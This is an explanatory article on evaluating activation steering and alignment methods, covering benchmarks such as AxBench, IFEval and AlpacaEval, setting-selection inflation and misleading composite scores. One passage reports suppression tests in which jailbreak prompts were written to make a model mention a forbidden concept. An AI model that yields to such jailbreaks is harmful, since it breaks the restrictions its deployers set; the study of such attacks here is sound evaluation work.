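# Out-of-domain evaluation of activation steering and alignment interventions

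## What is being tested, and what counts as out of domain

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes while generating text, leaving its weights, the parameters set in training, unchanged. Alignment training, the more familiar method, changes the weights so that the model answers helpfully, declines harmful requests or keeps to the format a user asked for. Researchers usually develop both kinds of method against a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A good score may mean that the method controls the behaviour wherever it occurs, or only that it fits that benchmark's prompts, answer format and scoring rule. Out-of-domain evaluation tries to distinguish these possibilities by changing the conditions and measuring again.

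### Adding a direction to the activations

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which updates it with information from the other tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate vectors are called activations, and in current models they often have more than a thousand entries (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

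Steering rests on an observation about these vectors: some features that people can name, such as sentiment or truthfulness, correspond roughly to directions in the space of activations. Moving an activation along such a direction strengthens the feature in the text. Braun judges the strong version of this claim, that all features work this way, almost certainly false, but finds abundant evidence that some do. The basic intervention is one addition at a chosen layer:

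h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, α is the steering factor and h′ is what the next layer receives. Setting α to zero leaves the model unsteered, and a negative α steers it away from the behaviour.

The common recipe for v is a difference of means. Researchers collect positive examples, which show the behaviour, and negative examples, which do not. They run the model on both, record the activations at one layer and subtract one average from the other:

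v = (mean activation on positive examples) − (mean activation on negative examples)

Suppose activations had only two entries and the target were a cheerful tone. Three cheerful answers give (4, 1), (5, 3) and (6, 2), with mean (5, 2). Three neutral answers give (1, 0), (2, 2) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 1). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (3, 1). If a new prompt gives the activation (1, 2), adding 0.5 times the vector moves it to (2.5, 2.5). Adding 2 times the vector moves it to (7, 4), which is higher in both entries than any cheerful example. The later layers then receive an input unlike anything the examples produced, and the text may become incoherent. If the second entry tracks answer length, steering for cheerfulness also has the side effect of making answers longer, because the cheerful examples averaged slightly higher on that entry.

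Papers differ in how they set the strength. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for comparing steering methods, rescale the difference of means to length one, then multiply it by a steering factor and by the largest activation they observed for the concept. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, use a strength that depends on the activation when they steer for output format. They push the activation along v until its position in that direction equals the average over the positive examples. In the toy case, this rule gives α = 1.2 and h′ = (4.6, 3.2). A factor of 2 therefore does not mean the same strength in every paper.

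They also differ in what they contrast, and each contrast can leave traces of its format in the vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, use multiple-choice questions and record the activation at the answer letter, once for the answer that shows the behaviour and once for the other. They shuffle which letter stands for the behaviour so that v does not simply encode the difference between "A" and "B". Stolfo and colleagues compare a request with the same request plus an instruction, for instance to produce valid JSON, and Wu and colleagues compare whole responses that do or do not express a concept.

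Some methods alter activations without adding a vector, and the same questions about evaluation apply to them. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, Kang and Kim (2026) multiply the stored "keys" of the instruction's tokens, which are the numbers that determine how much later tokens attend to them.

The two alternatives to steering are prompting and training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback collects people's preferences between answers and trains the model to produce what they prefer. Prompt steering asks for the behaviour directly. Wu and colleagues have a language model write a short prompt for each concept and put it in front of the user's instruction. Prompting is the natural baseline because it takes so little effort. Tan and colleagues point out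 that steering, unlike prompting, uses no room in the prompt and, unlike fine-tuning, leaves the parameters unchanged. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, add that a prompt has no setting for strength. These practical advantages do not bear on generalisation. A vector can overfit its contrast pairs, fine-tuned weights can overfit their training answers, and an engineer can tune a prompt too closely to one benchmark.

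### Four uses of data

A steering study can use data to build the vector, to choose the layer and steering factor, to test in domain, and to test out of domain. The second use is the easiest to overlook. Trying 14 steering factors and keeping the best doesn't require computing a new vector, but doing this on the test prompts still fits the method to them.

Tan and colleagues split each dataset, typically 1,000 questions, into 40% for building the vector, 10% for choosing the layer and 50% for testing. Wu and colleagues build each vector from 144 examples per concept. They then draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended user requests, choose the best of the 14 factors on five of them and report the score on the other five. The second five are held out but come from the same source, so this is an in-domain test. Yang and colleagues choose one factor per method on the same full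 set of English prompts they use to report the in-domain result, and they acknowledge that this may make the chosen setting look better than it is. This does not directly inflate their out-of-domain results, because they fixed the factor before testing any other language. But they compare those results with the in-domain figure, so if that figure is inflated, the drop looks larger than it is.

The choice of layer is also suspect. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a common procedure, which is to find the range of layers where steering reliably changes the target behaviour and then inject near the middle of that range. This gave layer 16 of 34 for Gemma-3-4B, 22 of 48 for Gemma-3-12B and 13 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B. The search measures only the target behaviour, so it does not favour layers with few side effects.

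### Three benchmarks and two meanings of "instruction following"

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions chosen to represent what users typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's answer and gives the probability that the tested one is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval began as a development metric for Alpaca and only later became a public leaderboard (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). Steering papers often borrow only the instructions, so a result on AlpacaEval may not be a win rate. Wu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, for example, instead have a judge grade each answer from 0 to 2 on the target concept, on relevance and on fluency.

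IFEval uses a program instead of a judge to score responses. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wrote 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints. The constraints are of 25 types that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, no commas, a reply entirely in JSON or a given closing phrase. Strict scoring checks the response as written. Loose scoring checks eight versions, with markdown asterisks, the first line or the last line removed in every combination, and passes the response if any version passes. This prevents a harmless "Sure, here it is" from causing a failure, but it can also pass a response that meets a word limit only after a line is removed. Both methods give the share of individual constraints met and the share of prompts with every constraint met. In the 2023 results, these four figures ranged from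 76.89% to 85.37% for the same GPT-4 responses. Later papers use different figures. Yang and colleagues use the strict prompt-level figure, Stolfo and colleagues use loose scoring, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four.

MT-Bench tests conversation with 80 multi-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, coding and the humanities. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. A follow-up question may ask the model to rewrite its previous answer, for example so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A language model grades the answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

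AlpacaEval-style grading and IFEval are both called tests of instruction following, but they measure different things. If the request is "Explain how vaccines work, without using commas," a clear explanation with one comma should get full marks for relevance but fail IFEval's check, while a comma-free paragraph on another topic would pass the check despite deserving a zero for relevance. Yang and colleagues report instruction relevance, a judge's grade of whether the response addresses the request, separately from constraint following, which is IFEval's strict accuracy on its own prompts. Wu and colleagues' "instruct score" is a relevance grade, so a steering method that does well on it may still produce responses that violate constraints such as word limits.

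Other teams also assess whether a response follows a constraint separately from how well it does the task. Stolfo and colleagues have GPT-4o write five yes-or-no questions about how well a response serves the underlying request, without showing it the constraint. Kang and Kim report format accuracy and task accuracy separately on grade-school maths problems, because a method can produce the right format but the wrong answer.

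### Kinds of shift

An out-of-domain test changes something in kind, and papers use the phrase for changes of very different size.

| What changes | Example | What a surviving gain argues against |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or system prompt | Tan and colleagues insert text that asks for more or less of the target behaviour | Dependence on the neutral prompts behind the vector |
| Answer format | A vector built from A/B questions, applied to free-form answers | Dependence on answer letters |
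| Dataset | Questions about the same behaviour from another source | Quirks of one question writer or generating model |
| Constraint type | A method built on word limits, tested on forbidden punctuation | Fitting to a list of known constraints |
| Language | Yang and colleagues move from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish | Dependence on English prompts |
| Unrelated task | Maths problems under a vector for cheerfulness | Damage to abilities outside the target |

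The last row measures side effects, such as a change in maths scores from a vector meant to make a model cheerful, whereas the first five rows mainly test whether the target effect carries over. A null result on side effects needs careful interpretation because, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* stresses, a side effect can show only where the affected behaviour has a chance to appear. For example, a vector that makes a model refuse more often will look harmless on prompts that give it no reason to refuse.

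Benchmarks already exist for some of these shifts. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses IFEval alongside IFBench, a newer test with 58 constraint types, and FollowBench, where a model judges whether responses meet constraints that no program can check, such as style. M-IFEval extends IFEval to French, Japanese and Spanish, according to *Inverse IFEval* (2025).

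Whether a benchmark is out of domain depends on the method being tested. IFEval is an unrelated task for the cheerfulness vector. It is a change of target for the data-selection methods in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*. Those methods improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but the gains did not carry over to IFEval. For Stolfo and colleagues, IFEval is in domain. They built their vectors from synthetic prompts to keep test prompts out, but they made those prompts by joining IFEval's base queries to descriptions of the instructions they wanted to steer for. The test prompts are therefore new to the method, but they share constraint types and base queries with the prompts used to build the vectors. Kang and Kim complicate the label further by having a language model rewrite IFEval's prompts to separate the task from the constraints, so that their method can find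 the constraints.

### What a surviving gain rules out

If a gain survives a shift, that is evidence against benchmark optimisation only for the parts of the evaluation that the shift changed. On AlpacaEval, for example, Dubois and colleagues raised the win rate of a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo from 50.0% to 64.3% just by prompting it to answer with as much detail as possible. New test questions would probably not have exposed this if the judge stayed the same, since some judges reward length itself. When Zheng and colleagues padded lists in MT-Bench answers with rephrased copies of the same items, two of the three judges preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, while the third, GPT-4, did so in 8.7%. Dubois and colleagues exposed the effect by changing the metric. After they corrected the win rate for length, the gain shrank from 14.3 points to 1.6.

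The same reasoning limits what the language test can show. Yang and colleagues change the language of the prompts but keep the same concepts, judge model and scoring formula. If steering still works in Korean, it does not depend on English prompts, but it may still depend on what that judge model scores highly.

Papers differ in how they measure how much of a gain survives. Yang and colleagues compute retention, the improvement over the unsteered model in the new languages divided by the improvement in English. An improvement of 0.6 points in English and 0.3 elsewhere gives a retention of 0.5. The vector may have transferred badly, or the model may be harder to steer in those languages with any vector, and the ratio does not distinguish between these explanations. Tan and colleagues divide instead by the effect of a vector built under the new conditions. If that vector does no better than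 the original vector, the original transferred as well as could be expected, and a low score under the new prompts is not evidence that the method was fitted to the original prompts.

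## Tests on the benchmark a method was developed for

How much of a method's gain remains under new conditions depends partly on how large the gain really was under the original ones. AxBench is useful for checking the original gain. Wu and colleagues built it to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning under the same conditions, and later papers have used it both to dispute its ranking of methods and to report higher scores.

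### From a list of concepts to a score

AxBench takes its concepts from descriptions of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. An SAE is a separate network trained to express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person could name. The public website Neuronpedia lists automatically generated descriptions of the features in GemmaScope, a set of SAEs for the Gemma models. Some describe topics, such as fishing or islands, and others are closer to typography, such as punctuation marks. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

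Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the 72 positive ones by answering instructions while working the concept into each answer. Gemma itself wrote the 72 negative ones by answering other instructions in its usual way. The two sets therefore differ in more than the concept. Different models wrote the answers, and the positive instructions for a concept all come from one genre (text, code or maths), while the negative ones mix all three. A difference of means captures all of these differences.

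The steered model answers the AlpacaEval instructions in at most 128 tokens. The judge grades each answer from 0 to 2 on concept, relevance and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, or zero if any grade is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the same grading and prints some examples. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol answers "Bonsoir" and then advises drinking responsibly. This answer gets 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so it scores 1.5 overall. Asked about Montgomery, Alabama, a model steered towards China recommends sights in Beijing. That answer gets 2 for concept but 0 for relevance, so it scores 0 overall.

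Wu and colleagues choose the factor on five separate instructions, so the five test instructions influence neither the vector nor its strength. But they test every vector on the concept it came from, so the scores cannot show how a method would handle a concept for which it had no examples. The judge that picks the factor also gives the final score, using the same rubric and formula. Suppose that at one factor the model answers every question normally and then adds a stock sentence about alcohol. If the judge scores such sentences too generously, that factor will score highest on the five selection instructions and do just as well on the five test instructions.

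### Prompting first, sparse autoencoders far behind

Wu and colleagues tested prompting and three kinds of fine-tuning: full supervised fine-tuning (SFT); LoRA, which trains small matrices that are added to the weights; and LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations. The steering methods include the difference of means, single SAE features, a linear probe (the direction that best separates positive from negative examples) and the team's own ReFT-r1, a single direction trained both to detect the concept and to produce it.

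| Method | Mean | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| SFT (20 concepts only) | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
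| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Prompting has the highest average score, though it is less than half of the maximum of 2. Its lead depends heavily on model size, even within the same benchmark. At layer 10 of the smaller model, prompting, LoReFT and ReFT-r1 score within 0.07 of one another, and a study confined to that layer would have found them nearly equal. On the larger model, prompting scores about 0.36 higher than on the smaller one, while ReFT-r1 does slightly worse.

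AxBench also measures how well each method detects a concept in a passage, and the ranking is very different from the one for steering. The linear probe is among the best detectors, with an average score of 0.940 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it is nearly useless for steering. A baseline that only counts words, without using the model's activations, scores 0.914, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in text written by language models. A high detection score on this synthetic text is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the concept inside the model. Steering is a harder test because the vector has to make the model produce the concept in answers to new instructions.

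### Picking the best of many settings

Splitting the instructions matters because the best of several noisy measurements is usually too high. Suppose ten steering factors all have a true score of 1.0, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 standard deviations, so the best measured score averages 1.0 + 0.2 × 1.54 ≈ 1.31, which is 0.31 too high purely by chance. With 100 factors, the best measured score averages about 1.50. If researchers measure the top-scoring factor again on new instructions, its expected score is 1.0.

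In real studies the inflation is usually smaller, because some factors really are better and all of them are tested on the same instructions, so their errors tend to be correlated. But averaging over many concepts does not remove it. If the factor for each of 500 concepts is chosen partly by luck, the average score is as inflated as the score for a typical concept. AxBench's split avoids this inflation but introduces an error in the other direction. With only five instructions to choose from, the procedure will sometimes pick a factor that isn't the best one, and the reported score will be lower than more careful tuning could achieve.

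Other papers report the best result from a grid of settings. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested which activations make the best steering vectors. The options included the activation at the last token of a prompt that requests the behaviour, before the model has answered, and the average over an answer that already shows the behaviour. For each option, they searched four source layers, four intervention layers and a range of strengths, and reported the highest success rate on the test questions. They counted an answer as a success if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. They acknowledge that the absolute success rates may overstate what a single setting chosen in advance would achieve.

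They also ran the check that shows how much this matters. Over five random splits, they chose all three settings on one set of questions and scored them on another:

| Model | Advantage of the last-token vectors, best setting reported | Same advantage, settings chosen on separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.305 | 0.281 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.313 | 0.287 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.217 | 0.198 |

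The advantage shrinks by less than a tenth in the held-out check, so Ye and colleagues' main finding does not depend on lucky settings. The drop is small partly because both options went through the same search, so much of the inflation cancels in the difference between their success rates. The success rates themselves may be inflated by more, but the held-out check gives only the differences between them.

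Keeping a method's best-scoring setting inflates its score, which biases a comparison when only one side has a setting to search. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compare steering methods with prompting on 50 AxBench concepts. For each steering method and concept, they try 11 strengths and keep the one with the highest score, a choice they describe as "not itself cross-validated". Prompting has no strength to tune, so its score is not inflated in this way. The comparison therefore favours steering, but prompting still scores higher on AxBench.

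### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results at least partly to the Neuronpedia labels, which often focus on individual words and miss broader ideas. If a label describes a feature wrongly, steering with that feature won't produce what the judge checks for, however strongly the feature affects the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag their own posts. For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which the feature was active, then found the tag that this share predicted best. A feature that is often active in posts tagged "baseball", and seldom in others, gets the label "baseball". They discarded rare tags, and features with little apparent influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best remaining feature-tag pairs. To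 steer the model, they fixed the feature's activation at one of 20 strengths. They chose the strength separately for each pair by cross-validation on 20 AlpacaEval instructions, so they never scored a strength on the instructions used to choose it.

On Gemma-2-9B, labels from several forums raised the SAE steering score to about 0.6, matching the LoRA score from AxBench. The SAEs in AxBench had scored 0.191 and 0.140 on that model. Prompting still scored higher than both LoRA and SAE steering with the forum labels.

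Jørgensen and Hansen set a separate strength for each feature and present this as a change from AxBench, which they understand to have used one value for all features. However, Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength independently for every concept in AxBench, so this probably explains little of the improvement. A control experiment also suggests this, because when Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their original Neuronpedia labels, the results were largely consistent with AxBench's. The new labels and the choice of features seem to account for most of the difference. The choice of features matters on its own, since the features their procedure selected steered better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels.

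Simpler labels could also have made the test easier for every method. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into an answer, and for a judge to recognise, than a description of some pattern in punctuation. Prompting clearly improved with the new labels. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that SAE steering mostly closed its gap with prompting on the concept grade, the only grade that depends on the label. This reply works for the comparison with prompting, because both methods faced the same labels, but not for the comparison with LoRA. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts, and nobody retrained LoRA on the Stack Exchange tags. If LoRA improved on easier concepts as prompting did, the SAEs would fall behind it again.

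Jørgensen and Hansen also test their procedure only on tags for which they found a well-matched feature, whereas AxBench gives every method the same list of concepts. Their result shows that SAEs can steer well towards concepts they represent clearly, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that no feature matches it.

The researchers developed the method on layer 32 of the model and tuned its parameters by hand on seven forums, checking the concept grades after each attempt. They held out layer 17 and four forums (chemistry, cooking, computer science and politics). Results varied somewhat between forums but were mostly similar, which is evidence that the parameters don't suit only one layer or a few subjects. However, the held-out tests used the same model family, judge and source of instructions. The researchers did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well using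 SAEs from a different project, which is a reason to read the result as one about Gemma and GemmaScope for now.

AxBench ranked complete pipelines, so its low score for "SAE" applies to GemmaScope features with Neuronpedia labels, and changing the labels was enough to overturn it. Difference of means scores 0.322 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B in AxBench but 0.48 at layer 21 in the experiments of Xenos and colleagues, who use fewer concepts, a different judge and a different scale of strengths, and who report the result at the best strength. Prompting scores 1.075 in the first study and 1.03 in the second. It has stayed at the top despite changes to the concepts, the judge and the wording of the prompt, but the order of the methods below it has changed.

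### Higher scores on AxBench since 2025

Several of AxBench's creators went on to improve steering on it. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that earlier vectors did badly partly because of how researchers trained them. The usual objective makes the model more likely to produce answers that contain the concept. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. While the vector is active, training increases this quantity:

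Δ⁺ = β × (log-probability of the concept answer ÷ its length) − (log-probability of the plain answer ÷ its length)

The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model assigns the concept answer a low probability. A second term favours the plain answer when the vector's direction is removed from the activations. The method is "reference-free" because it does not penalise the steered model for moving away from the original one. An ordinary model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, so such a penalty would work against steering. Training also varies the steering factor at random so that the vector does not depend on one strength.

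Wu, Yu and colleagues trained on 72 pairs per concept and tested models from 2 to 27 billion parameters. They report that RePS beats all existing steering methods trained with the usual objective and substantially narrows the gap with prompting. As in AxBench, each vector was trained on examples of its own concept, so these gains are in-domain. Their suppression tests, which measure whether a method keeps a concept out of the answer, go further by including jailbreak prompts written to defeat that restriction. RePS moves ahead of prompting on this task, withstanding attacks that defeated an instruction in the prompt, because a user's message can override an instruction but cannot remove a change to the activations.

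Xenos and colleagues reach higher scores with a different method, Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), which requires no training. CCS subtracts the average over all concepts, rather than the mean of a concept-free set, from the target concept's mean activation. It then keeps only the directions along which the target's examples stand out more than those of the other concepts. The subtraction may help with the mismatch in AxBench's training data. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples for every concept, so subtracting their average should largely cancel its style.

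They tested the idea by adding a confound to the training data. For ten AxBench concepts, they rebuilt the training sets so that about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. When they subtracted only the overall average, the score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. With the full method, it fell by 12%, to 0.543. Because the experiment changes the training data but not the test, it shows that the full method's vector depends less on accidental features of the examples used to build it, which a higher AxBench score alone would not show.

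On Gemma-2-9B, CCS scores 0.84, against 0.53 for the next best steering method and 1.03 for prompting. Part of its lead over the next method comes from tuning, because CCS has two settings besides strength that are chosen separately for each concept. With both fixed for all concepts, the score falls to 0.70, and a little over half of the lead remains. Xenos and colleagues describe the 50 concepts as "held-out", but the method still builds each vector from labelled examples of that concept.

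CCS beats prompting on the paper's three other benchmarks. On Gemma-2-9B, it scores 82.4 out of 100 for expressing personality traits, compared with 70.4 for prompting, and 89.4 for emotions, compared with 76.7. The choice of strength again favours steering, but with 89 to 100 test prompts per personality trait, a 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to luck. AxBench's concepts are mostly things for the model to mention, which a prompt can request in one sentence. Prompting's first place on AxBench is therefore strong evidence that it works well for getting a model to mention a topic, but much weaker evidence that it works well for changing a model's manner.

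Xenos and colleagues also took vectors beyond the single question and answer on which they had tuned them. They chose the settings on the first turn of a conversation with Qwen3-8B and kept them for 20 turns, using five concepts and 30 conversations per method. The measure was the share of replies that both contained the concept and were at least passably fluent, averaged over the first three and the last three turns:

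| Method | First turns | Last turns |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 93% | 80% |
| Prompting | 91% | 71% |
| Difference of means | 36% | 10% |

The difference of means lost almost three quarters of its successes, mostly because the text became repetitive. A test of single answers would have missed this. CCS declined much less and ended ahead of prompting. But the judge did not grade relevance after the first turn, so a fluent later reply that contained the concept but ignored the user's question would still count as a success.

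## How composite scores can mislead

Every AxBench steering score combines three grades into one number, and some alignment papers combine results from three separate benchmarks. Any formula for combining measures sets how much a gain on one makes up for a loss on another, such as how much relevance makes up for a weaker concept, or how much helpfulness makes up for unsafe answers. Two methods can therefore get the same score and behave quite differently. In out-of-domain tests, a composite can also hold fairly steady while one of its parts drops sharply.

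### The harmonic mean of three grades

Written out for the grades for concept (c), relevance (r) and fluency (f), in that order, AxBench's harmonic mean is:

score = 3 ÷ (1/c + 1/r + 1/f), or 0 if any grade is 0

Suppose the target concept is baseball and the user asks for a pasta recipe. A fluent answer about food at baseball stadiums that gives only half a recipe might earn 2 for concept, 1 for instruction-following and 2 for fluency, which gives a composite score of 3 ÷ (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A complete recipe with one passing mention of baseball might earn 1, 2 and 2, which also gives 1.5. The composite score therefore doesn't distinguish the answer that is better evidence of strong steering from the one that is more useful to the user.

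The formula does handle the most common steering failure well. If the model ignores the recipe and writes a fluent essay on baseball, its grades are (2, 0, 2). An ordinary average would be 1.33, higher than the 1.0 for a mediocre (1, 1, 1), and would encourage researchers to steer ever more strongly. The harmonic mean is zero. For this reason, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) use the AxBench formula in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, where they steer feedback on students' code towards the levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills from remembering to creating. They consider the formula a stricter test than asking a judge which level the feedback belongs to, because it heavily penalises methods that force the concept in and make the text less coherent.

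The composite score depends heavily on whether the judge gives a 0 or a 1. When the other two grades are 2, raising the third from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 to the score, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds only 0.5. A normal answer with a stock sentence about the concept added would score 1.5 if the judge gave it a 1 for the concept and 2 on the other two grades, well above prompting's best AxBench score of 1.075.

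The order of averaging matters too. One method might be perfect on half its responses and off-topic on the rest, so that its grades alternate between (2, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 2), while another always gets (1, 1, 1). If researchers take the harmonic mean of each response's grades and then average across responses, as AxBench does, both methods score 1.0. If they average each grade across responses first, the erratic method has grades of (2, 1, 2) and scores 1.5, which is 50% higher than the mediocre method's 1.0. Neither result shows that the first method's failures are all off-topic answers, or that discarding those answers and trying again would fix most of them.

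### Truthful answers and informative answers

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. A model can avoid stating falsehoods by always replying "I have no comment", so researchers also grade whether each answer is informative and combine the two results. Some multiply the truthful rate by the informative rate, while others count the answers that are both truthful and informative.

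Multiplying the truthful rate by the informative rate gives the share of answers that are both only if truthful answers are exactly as likely to be informative as any others. If half of a model's answers are truthful but uninformative and the other half are informative but false, each rate is 50% and the product is 25%, but no answer is both. If instead half the answers are both truthful and informative and the rest are neither, the product is still 25%, but the share that are both is 50%.

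*Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2025) defines its measure as the proportion of responses that meet both criteria, but its formula multiplies the two rates. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) uses the same formula.

The choice can change which method wins. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, compare their method, COBRAS, with earlier ones. COBRAS recalculates the steering direction and strength for each activation instead of adding one fixed vector. They print both rates and a combined score, and the combined score is not the product, so they appear to have scored each answer separately. These are some of their results for Falcon-7B, in per cent, with the products added:

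| Method | Truthful | Informative | Product of the rates | Reported combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 32.1 | 96.5 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| SphericalSteer | 62.9 | 71.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| COBRAS | 45.5 | 93.4 | 42.5 | 40.3 |

Multiplying the truthfulness and informativeness rates would rank SphericalSteer first, but the reported scores rank COBRAS first. If the reported score is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, most of SphericalSteer's gain in truthfulness came from uninformative answers. It raised the share of truthful answers by 30.8 points but the reported score by only 8.6. COBRAS raised the share of truthful answers by 13.4 points and the reported score by 11.2.

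Scoring each answer still leaves the problem of how to weigh truthfulness against informativeness. On Mistral-7B, COBRAS has a combined score of 66.4 and ODESteer has 65.2, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. But COBRAS is truthful in 85.2% of answers and informative in 80.3%, while ODESteer is truthful in 73.9% and informative in 91.1%. COBRAS therefore suits someone who mainly wants to avoid false statements, and ODESteer suits someone who needs a real answer each time. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas report only the combined score on TruthfulQA, which rises from 67.5% to 74.1% when they steer a Qwen model. A product of 74% could come from a model that is truthful and informative in 86% of answers each, or from one that is truthful in only 75% and informative in 99%.

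### Trading safety for helpfulness

The two papers by Kashyap and colleagues are about alignment training, and their main composite covers more ground. The 2025 paper introduces TrinityX and the 2026 paper AlignX. Both systems train separate components for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and a router decides how much weight each component gets for a given request. The researchers measure helpfulness by win rate on AlpacaEval. For harmlessness they use 3,021 questions from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and have a moderation model flag unsafe replies. For honesty they use half of TruthfulQA. They then compute:

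average = (win rate + truthful-informative rate − unsafe rate) ÷ 3

Kashyap and colleagues' composite score adds two measures, subtracts the percentage of unsafe replies and divides by three, so it ranges from −33.3 for the worst possible model to 66.7 for a perfect one. A model that is unsafe in every reply but otherwise perfect scores (100 + 100 − 100) ÷ 3 = 33.3, the same as a completely safe model with 50% on each of the other measures. Subtracting the unsafe rate does explicitly penalise safety violations, as Kashyap and colleagues say, but one extra point of win rate cancels one extra point of unsafe replies, and few people who deploy a model would accept that trade at every unsafe rate.

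The average score in the AlignX paper gives equal weight to win rate, safety and truthful-informative rate, which affects the rankings. One TrinityX variant, listed under honesty, gives unsafe output in 2.13% of cases and averages 48.69. The full version of TrinityX gives unsafe output in 30.03% of cases, 14 times as often, but averages 55.12. It ranks higher because its win rate is 11 points higher and its truthful-informative rate is 36 points higher, which together outweigh the 28-point increase in unsafe output.

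Composite scores can also mislead when missing results are counted as zero. For RAHF, an earlier method for improving helpfulness, Kashyap and colleagues list a truthful-informative rate of 87.44 and dashes for the other two measures, but still give an average of 29.14, which is 87.44 divided by three. This treats both the missing win rate and the missing unsafe rate as zero, which is the worst possible win rate but the best possible unsafe rate. If RAHF had matched AlignX's win rate and unsafe rate on LLaMA-2-7B, its average would have been 47.1, higher than that of any method in that part of the table. The averages of 6.06 and 1.30 for Aligner, a baseline for harmlessness and honesty, also count missing results as zero.

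The headline result in the AlignX abstract is a 171.5% gain in win rate, along with a 110.1% gain in the truthful-informative rate and 4.3% fewer safety violations. These figures come from the first training stage on LLaMA-2-7B, and they compare AlignX with H3Fusion, an earlier system that merges several separately aligned models. The same table includes TrinityX, a much stronger baseline:

| First training stage, LLaMA-2-7B | Win rate | Truthful-informative | Unsafe |
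|---|---|---|---|
| H3Fusion | 13.79 | 18.82 | 42.00 |
| TrinityX | 36.75 | 40.66 | 41.03 |
| AlignX | 37.45 | 39.60 | 40.20 |
| Change from H3Fusion to AlignX | +172% | +110% | −4% |
| Change from TrinityX to AlignX | +2% | −3% | −2% |

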